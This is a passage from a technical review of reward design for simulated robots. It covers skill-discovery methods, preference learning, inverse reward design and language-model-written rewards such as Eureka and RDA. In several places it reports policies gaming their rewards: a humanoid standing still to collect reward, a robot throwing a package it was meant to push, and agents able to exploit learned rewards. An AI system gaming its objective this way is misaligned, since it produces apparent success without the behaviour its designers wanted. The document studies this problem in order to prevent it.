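The choice of score shapes the field more slowly, by determining which methods look successful. The LSD team counted how many one-unit squares of floor the robot's skills visited, and later papers used similar counts. In a *COLLIE* test in which the Ant should avoid holes, DIAYN scored about 4 and METRA 1,179. Because the count measures only where the robot goes, an Ant that stayed where four squares meet and performed a different somersault under every skill would also score about 4. Park and colleagues also tested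 LSD on tasks in which the Ant had to turn or flip to a given orientation, and it beat DIAYN and DADS there too.

### Twenty recordings for a humanoid with 69 actions

Good objectives and careful settings were not enough for more complex bodies. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* reports that METRA scored close to zero on every task with the simulated humanoid used for the Motivo model. METRA needed either unlabelled motion data or a restricted list of variables to do better.

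Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, got similar results with a humanoid that has 359 observations and 69 actions. Under METRA, its arms, legs, torso and head moved independently of one another, and DIAYN's behaviours were no more meaningful. Their remedy, RGSD, organises the space of skills around recorded human motion before the humanoid starts to explore, whereas other methods explore first and then organise the results into skills.

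The recordings consist of 20 clips, each 2 to 5 seconds long, so the whole collection lasts under two minutes. It contains five walking turns, six running turns, two sidesteps, three backward movements and four punches. A network μ turns each state into a direction, represented by a list of 16 numbers of length 1. Training takes a state a, another state p from the same clip, and states n_j from other clips, and minimises

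loss = −log [ exp(μ(a)ᵀμ(p)/T) / ( exp(μ(a)ᵀμ(p)/T) + Σ exp(μ(a)ᵀμ(n_j)/T) ) ]

where T is a constant. If all states point the same way and there is one n, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If a and p agree and n points the opposite way, the loss falls to 0.13 when T is 1. Training therefore pulls each clip together into a single direction and pushes different clips apart.

The reward then has the same form as DIAYN's. Up to a constant, the log probability of skill z in state s becomes

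r = κ μ(s)ᵀz

where κ is fixed. The product μ(s)ᵀz is 1 when the state's direction matches z, 0.5 when they are 60 degrees apart and 0 at a right angle. If z is the direction of a running clip, the robot earns the most by being in states from that clip. The reward for telling skills apart has become a reward for imitation.

RGSD trains one policy in two ways at once:

1. In 70% of the simulations, the robot starts in a pose from one of the clips and z is that clip's direction. The episode ends if its body strays too far from the recording.
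2. In the other 30%, the robot also starts in a recorded pose, but the algorithm draws z at random. A copy of μ keeps learning to recognise these new skills, as in DIAYN, with a penalty for drifting from the original.

Because both parts share a policy, the balance and coordination that the robot learns from the clips carry over to directions between them.

For each clip, Rho and colleagues generated 500 attempts and measured the average distance between the robot's body parts and the recorded ones. They also computed the FID, which compares the overall statistics of the generated and recorded motion. A lower FID means more natural motion. For running, the FID was 132 for DIAYN, 140 for METRA and 9.4 for RGSD. The table also covers three methods that train a discriminator to tell the robot's motion from recordings. Each cell gives the distance in centimetres, then the FID.

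| Motion | ASE | CALM | Motivo | RGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 8.2 / 2.9 | 7.2 / 1.4 | 10.9 / 1.7 | 7.4 / 4.7 |
| Running | 16.4 / 11.3 | 15.0 / 13.9 | 15.4 / 4.9 | 7.7 / 9.4 |
| Sidestepping | 10.3 / 22.2 | 11.8 / 3.2 | 11.8 / 1.4 | 6.7 / 8.0 |
| Moving backward | 11.6 / 62.6 | 10.1 / 45.8 | 8.6 / 2.1 | 6.7 / 4.0 |
| Punching | 9.0 / 4.9 | 9.2 / 4.2 | 8.1 / 2.8 | 7.7 / 8.8 |

RGSD followed the recordings most closely in every case but walking, where CALM was 2 millimetres better. Motivo's movements were more natural in all five cases, so the choice between RGSD and Motivo depends on whether precision or style matters more. The team removed some extra techniques from ASE and CALM to isolate the central ideas, so these figures don't show those two methods at their best.

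RGSD discovers skills as well as copying them, because it learns variations on the movements in its clips. From a few sidestepping clips, it learned sidesteps that turn by different amounts, and its punches reached targets that no clip contained. CALM's movements became much less natural when the researchers used directions near a clip's own direction instead of that exact direction. Its FID for walking rose from 1.4 to 15.5, while RGSD's scores stayed roughly stable. RGSD can't yet combine skills, such as punching while walking.

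RGSD builds on DIAYN because METRA didn't work with the recordings. The problem was that the humanoid's state describes its pose relative to its own body, so the state returns to its starting value after each full stride. METRA's rewards add up to the total change in φ, which is zero over a full stride, so walking earns no reward. The team considered adding the robot's position on the floor, but position can grow without limit, so METRA would reward any form of travel and neglect everything else. Adding a clock made training unstable. Whether METRA learns to walk therefore depends a good deal on whether someone chose to include position in the state.

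### Videos, prompts and sorted clips

Guidance can also come from videos or text instead of motion capture. For DoDont (2024), a person supplies instruction videos. As *COLLIE* describes it, a classifier learns to tell expert behaviour from other behaviour, and its output replaces the distance in an objective like METRA's, so changes that look like the expert's count for more. LGSD (2024) takes a written prompt and uses a language model to judge how far apart states are in meaning. Rho and colleagues write that both methods still struggle with bodies that have many joints, because the guidance is too general to help with individual movements. Rho is also the first author of LGSD, which makes the criticism more credible.

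People can also give feedback while the agent learns. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), a person sorts short clips into named behaviours, such as running or flipping, or marks them irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. The agent receives a reward for behaviour that fits its assigned category, as well as for exploring and for keeping skills distinct.

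The labels are useful partly because undirected exploration produces little behaviour that people want. When the algorithm picked clips at random, the labeller judged only 15% of the quadruped's clips and 2% of the Hopper's to be relevant. Choosing clips more carefully raised the share of relevant clips above half for each body.

After fine-tuning, skills learned with 1,400 labels had a better than even chance of beating each rival method's skills on a randomly chosen later task. Without fine-tuning, skills learned with only 40 labels still did better than those of ComSD, a method that uses no feedback. But a program computed the labels from the later tasks' reward functions, so in this test the labels supplied the task reward in another form.

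The team also ran one small trial with the authors as human labellers. In about 20 minutes they gave 400 labels for a point moving around a circular room. They disagreed with the program on 30% of the labels, yet the learned skills looked much the same.

### Keeping skills out of danger

Some of the skills DIAYN learns involve falling over. METRA mostly learns skills that move the agent around, and these can take it into dangerous areas as readily as safe ones. Either could damage a real robot, but hand-weighted penalties like those used for the A1 can reduce that risk.

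*COLLIE* asks a person to label short clips as good, neutral or bad. For any new state, let d_b, d_n and d_g be the distances, in terms of φ, to the nearest state with each label. The algorithm multiplies METRA's reward by

w = ( exp(−d_n) + 2 exp(−d_g) ) / ( exp(−d_b) + exp(−d_n) + exp(−d_g) )

At a good state with distances of 2, 1 and 0, w is 1.58. At a bad state with distances of 0, 1 and 2, it is 0.42, so the same movement earns almost four times as much reward at the good state.

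The table gives safe squares minus unsafe squares, averaged over five runs. *COLLIE* used 40 labels for the Ant and HalfCheetah, and 100 for the two robots that learn from images. The researchers adapted DoDont to work without its expert videos. "Ideal guidance" means weights they designed by hand.

| Task | METRA | DoDont, adapted | COLLIE | Ideal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, head north | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
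| Ant, stay within an area | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid holes | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| HalfCheetah, go right | −8 | 83 | 102 | 98 |
| Quadruped (images), head north | −201 | 115 | 128 | 113 |
| Humanoid (images), avoid holes | 22 | 76 | 81 | 75 |

Forty labels were enough to make the Ant mostly avoid forbidden ground, which had made up most of its coverage without them. When the only hazards were holes, the labels did not help. A program that knew the exact boundaries again supplied the labels.

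The weights also create a possible loophole. METRA's rewards sum to zero when the robot returns to its starting point, but the weighted rewards don't. With these weights, a robot that moves out through a good area and back through a bad one gains about 1.15 for each unit of φ, as the bicycle gained by circling. The robots' wide coverage suggests that they rarely did this, but a designer should watch for it where the good area is small.

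Other methods impose a condition instead of a weight. A safety-aware method from 2023 requires the user to write constraints as formulas. SMERL, one of the methods in the 2022 neuroevolution comparison, rewards variety only when a skill's task return is within 10% of the best known.

How much variety is lost depends on the condition. For an Ant whose only task reward was a penalty for effort, DADS without that reward had a QD-score of 350,000, while SMERL's version of DADS had 4,150. Standing still takes the least effort, so almost no other behavior met the condition. For a HalfCheetah rewarded for running, SMERL's version lowered the score only from 797,000 to 751,000.

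### Has the specification problem only moved?

A sceptic could call all of this reward design under another name. The x-y prior pushes an Ant to travel, and researchers then test the Ant on travelling. The sorted clips contained the later task rewards. Even with 20 good recordings, somebody has to write a reward for the later task, and that reward can still go wrong.

Rho and colleagues ran into this when they asked their humanoid to reach a goal by sidestepping. The reward at each step was

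r = exp(−d²) + exp(−‖z − z_m‖²)

where d is the distance to the goal and z_m is the direction of the sidestepping clip. Both terms are always positive, and a fall ended the episode. The controller trained on ASE's skills learned to stand still and collect the reward. It even got the best score for natural movement, 20.4, compared with 34.3 for RGSD and 46.7 for CALM.

But choosing two coordinates or 20 clips takes much less work than tuning ten weights, and the results seem to change less abruptly when the choice is poor. For the earlier robot that could stand, walk or run, raising the effort weight from 0.2 to 0.3 replaced walking with standing still. Halving *COLLIE*'s labels from 40 to 20 lowered the north-going Ant's average score from 1,333 to 1,036, and cutting them to ten lowered it to 801. Random labels near the boundary reduced the average to 1,084 at worst. Some runs scored well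 below these averages, though, since the standard deviation with ten labels was 654.

The failures are also easier to notice. A discriminator with the wrong inputs typically produces poses that anyone watching can see are useless, whereas a flawed task reward can produce a high return that looks like success until somebody checks the behaviour. This advantage depends on a person inspecting the skills in simulation first. It doesn't help if a robot explores on real hardware and reaches the stairs before anyone has labelled them as bad.

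The second view seems closer to the truth for simulated robots, but the evidence for it is indirect. Programs with exact knowledge of the task supplied nearly all the labels, and specialists chose the features and clips. The Hungry Thirsty study counted how often people wrote a reward that failed. A comparable study would ask one group to write a reward for a task and another to provide features or examples for the same task, then count the failures in each group.

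## Can people, demonstrations or language models supply the reward instead?

A designer who wants one particular behaviour can still use a task reward without writing its formula. An algorithm can fit a reward to people's judgements or to recorded movement, and a language model can write one as code. Each method introduces its own errors, which an agent can exploit just as it exploits mistakes in a handwritten reward.

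### Learning a reward from comparisons

Many people who couldn't do a backflip, or write a reward for one, can tell which of two attempts looks better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such judgements to train simulated robots and Atari agents. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward from these choices while the agent trained on that reward.

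Let R_A be the sum of the network's rewards over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The network predicts the person's choice with

P(person prefers A) = exp(R_A) / ( exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) )

If R_A is 3 and R_B is 2, the predicted probability of choosing A is 73%. The loss is minus the log of the predicted probability of the person's choice, so it is 0.31 if they pick A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training reduces this loss over all the answers so far, which raises the reward for whatever the preferred clips have in common.

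People also make careless mistakes, so the team assumed that 10% of answers are random. If the network gave an answer a probability of 0.1%, this assumption lowers the loss for that answer from 6.9 to 3.0, which limits how much a mistake could distort the reward.

Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the 700 comparisons used for each simulated robot task took 35 to 58 minutes. With 15 minutes to 5 hours of feedback, agents learned most of the robot and Atari tasks without seeing the true reward. On some tasks they did better than agents trained on the true reward, possibly because people's answers favoured useful intermediate steps. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

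Comparisons between clips of the same length can't determine the zero point of the reward, because adding 5 to the reward for every step raises both clips' total rewards equally and doesn't change the predictions. But the zero point matters if a fall ends the episode, as with the per-step bonus for walking robots.

A learned reward is also reliable only for behaviour similar to the clips that people have judged. Suppose those clips show a robot standing or lying down, and people prefer standing. The network might learn to reward head height. The agent could then learn to leap, which would earn more reward than any clip of standing, even though nobody has judged a leap. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training kept agents from exploiting such weaknesses.

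New comparisons don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, notes that the standard formula doesn't model people's systematic biases, so it can estimate their preferences poorly.

### Demonstrations and recorded motion

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, assuming that the expert is close to optimal. A common version extends the comparison formula to all possible trajectories. It assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return, then searches for a reward that makes the demonstrations likely.

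Several rewards can usually explain the same demonstration. If an expert walks down a hall into a kitchen, the reward could be for entering the kitchen or for leaving the hall. The two rewards lead to different behaviour if the hall has a second exit. Inferring a reward from demonstrations also requires a demonstration, which Christiano and colleagues note is hard to provide for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a person's.

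Motion imitation doesn't try to infer why the expert moved. One version rewards the robot for matching a recording's joint angles and speeds, which requires it to keep time with the recording. Adversarial motion imitation is less strict. A discriminator learns to tell short pieces of the robot's motion from recorded ones, and the robot earns reward for fooling it. If D is the probability the discriminator gives to the motion being recorded, a common reward is

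r = −log(1 − D)

This gives 0.11 when D is 10%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 2.30 when it is 90%. As the robot improves, the discriminator trains on its new movements and becomes harder to fool. The policy and the discriminator compete here, whereas in DIAYN they help each other.

BFM-Zero used a discriminator of this type to keep the real G1 humanoid's movements close to its 40 recordings. The discriminator scores only style, so a robot can earn a high reward by standing still if the recordings include similar standing. Designers therefore often add a task reward, and must then choose weights again. Suppose a relaxed walk scores 0.3 for speed and 0.9 for style, while a hurried shuffle scores 0.9 and 0.4. With equal weights, the shuffle gets the higher total, 1.3 to 1.2. If style counts one and a half times as much as speed, the walk does, 1.65 to 1.5.

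The formula above is also always positive, so, like a bonus for staying alive, it can reward a robot for delaying success.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, starts with a reward that a person has already written. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to cross various kinds of ground. She doesn't think about lava, because the places she has in mind contain none. The reward therefore includes no penalty for lava, and the robot drives into it when it later encounters some.

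The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp( β × true return of the resulting policy in training )

where β measures how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one. In an environment without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour. The written reward is therefore equally good evidence for both, and the robot should remain unsure about lava.

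Being uncertain about the lava's value isn't enough to make the robot avoid it. Suppose the route through the lava takes 5 steps, the route around it takes 9, and each step subtracts 1 from the return. The robot considers it equally likely that crossing the lava is worth +10, 0 or −10. The short route then returns 5, −5 or −15, an average of −5, which is better than the −9 for going around. A robot that maximises the average return therefore crosses the lava. One that maximises the worst-case return goes around, because −9 is better than −15.

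Such a robot will also avoid a harmless carpet if its designer never thought about carpets. More evidence can reduce this caution. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the algorithm infers one true reward from all of them. If one environment contains lava, the reward written for it provides evidence about lava.

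*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the method also requires a set of possible true rewards and a prior over them. The method's most doubtful assumption is that the written reward works well where the designer tested it. In the Hungry Thirsty study, more than half the participants submitted a reward that failed in a layout they knew could occur. The method would treat such a reward as good evidence of what the participant wanted.

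### From searching over weights to writing code

A computer can also run the designer's usual cycle of training an agent, checking the result and changing the reward. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* did this for the weights of the standard rewards. The search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, and used the scores of finished agents to choose the next weights. On the Humanoid, with soft actor-critic and distance as the metric, tuning the reward produced a 489% improvement over tuning settings such as the learning rate. But training 1,000 agents for 2 million steps each takes 2 billion steps, and the search couldn't add new terms to the reward.

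Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, removed that limit by having the language model GPT-4 write the whole reward as code. Their system, Eureka, works as follows:

1. It gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the robot's state and actions, but no existing reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. Some contain bugs, but at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment tested.
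3. Eureka trains a policy on each working reward and scores it with the task metric, such as the success rate.
4. It takes the reward whose policy scored highest and lists how the value of each term, and the task metric, changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads that reward and its statistics and writes 16 revised versions, and the process returns to step 3.

Each search lasts five rounds of up to 16 policies, and the team ran five searches per environment, for a total of up to 400 trained policies. The statistics help because the final score alone doesn't show which term caused a failure. For example, if a term hardly changes during training, the policy probably isn't learning from it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, reports that removing the statistics lowered Eureka's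 average score by 28.6% on one set of tasks.

A published example for a hand that turns an object shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of these revisions. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced the distance with exp(−10 × distance), which rewards getting close. Another revision added an "angular velocity penalty" for spinning faster than 0.5 radians per second. As printed, its formula subtracts about 0.12 at 0.6 radians per second but only 0.001 at 1.5, so it hardly penalises fast spinning. People can find such errors by reading the reward code, but only if someone checks it.

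Ma and colleagues tested Eureka in 29 environments with 10 kinds of robot, including pairs of five-fingered hands. They report that its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In their detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all 9 tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure appears to include ties.

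The human rewards had an advantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them. But Eureka could choose among hundreds of candidates using the same metric later used to score the winner, while each human reward was a single entry. The result shows that a language model with a good metric and a lot of training compute can match or beat published rewards, but not that the model understands the task better than the experts did.

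### Six methods with equal budgets

Later systems made the search more elaborate. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) organised the candidate rewards into a tree, so that the language model could return to earlier ideas and combine them. It reported better results than earlier methods on 17 tasks. But such papers typically test a new method with its own code, models and training settings, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement.

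*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of these methods in one framework, called BIRD. The same language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards. Each method trained 40 policies per search, except one that trained 4. The 21 tasks covered robot arms, the standard MuJoCo bodies, robots that care for patients, and humanoids.

REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward functions and combines the best ones, did best on every set of tasks except the humanoid one. The other methods did not differ consistently. The method that trained a tenth as many policies did worse, but by less than the difference in training would suggest.

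The researchers then tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most of its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- using task success to score the candidates
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

The researchers next started from an existing method, tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks, and added five fairly simple design choices to the method. The resulting method ranked second over all 21 tasks, behind a version that scored candidates with each benchmark's own reward or success measure. The order didn't change when they left out the tasks they had used for development.

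More rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward. Closeness to that reward was also almost uncorrelated with the resulting policy's score (−0.08 and +0.08 on two sets of tasks). This supports the view that a reward's quality depends on the policy an algorithm learns from it.

The benchmark scores are imperfect. Besides the humanoids that scored highly with unnatural gaits, the researchers found a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Two of the researchers rated videos for how completely the robot had done its task. The table compares their ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

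| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo bodies | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Patient care | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

For the humanoids, the raters saw much less walking and crawling than the scores implied. For patient care, the raters may have been wrong, because the videos often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. There were only two raters, and both knew the purpose of the study, but they disagreed with the scores enough to show that a higher score doesn't prove better behaviour.

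### A package that the robot should have pushed

Eureka selects rewards using a success test, which may check only the result. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target without losing contact. They say that the rewards written by people and by Eureka made the robot kick or throw the package. Throwing it to the target also passes the success test.

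Their system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), adds a step in which a model that can interpret images divides the instruction into subtasks, scores each one from video frames of the robot and describes what went wrong. In one round, the humanoid pushed the package by leaning its torso against it. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If one hand scores 0.8 and the other 0.1, the robot gets a tenth of that reward.

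Lee and colleagues tested 12 tasks with a robot arm on a table and 4 with a humanoid. "Alignment" measures how well the behaviour followed the instruction.

| Reward | Arm: alignment | Arm: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

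On the humanoid tasks, RDA followed instructions much better than Eureka but succeeded slightly less often. On the package task, RDA reached a 100% success rate early in the search, when its alignment was only 0.30. Further revisions raised alignment to 0.68, though the success rate alone would have given no reason to make them.

GPT-5 wrote the rewards and judged the videos during the search, and another language model, GPT-4.1, gave the final alignment scores. Lee and colleagues used a different model for the final scoring to reduce bias, but both models come from OpenAI and may make similar errors. Grading with a language model also favours RDA, which selects rewards using a similar judgement. The paper describes the scores as ratings of 1 to 5 divided by 5, so none should be below 0.2, but it reports 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task.

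BIRD reports that, on policies with high benchmark scores, its image-reading model's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on such ratings may therefore have trouble improving policies that are already good.

*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboForge, a system in which a language model designs a movement for the robot to imitate, trains a policy, and then revises the movement, the reward or both. It trained at most three policies per task. Across 19 tasks on four robots, 57 people gave RoboForge an average rating of 3.97. A version that never revised the movement got 3.60, and a Eureka-style method that revised only the reward got 2.10. Showing the robot how to move therefore seems to help a great deal, even when the demonstration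 comes from a language model.

### What automated rewards need, compared with reward-free learning

Most of these systems need someone to supply a test of success. This is easy when the goal is to get a package to a target, but hard when the goal is a natural walk. Judging behavior from video removes the need for a test but introduces the judge's errors.

The systems also need a simulator that resembles the real world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a reward that Eureka developed for a four-legged robot in simulation, without varying the physics or asking for safe behaviour. The real robot didn't move forward. A successor called DrEureka varied the physics and asked for safe behaviour, and its best policy walked at 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed policy.

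Training usually takes the most resources. Lee and colleagues estimate that one RDA search takes 20 to 40 GPU-hours for an arm task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task. In BIRD, a search took 40 million steps for most tasks, so ten such tasks would take 400 million. GenDa took 10 million steps to learn a humanoid's skills without a task reward, then 20,000 to train a controller to reach goals. At that rate, ten tasks sharing those skills would take 10.2 million steps. But GenDa's tests mostly involved moving to a place, and nobody has shown that such skills would let a humanoid push a package with both hands.

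The two approaches can also work together. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes InterEvolve, which tests candidate rewards on a pre-trained behavioural foundation model instead of training a new policy for each one. Motivo is a model of this type. Across eight groups of humanoid tasks, InterEvolve succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 18.0% for a human-written reward. The search took 2.1 GPU-hours per group, not counting pre-training.
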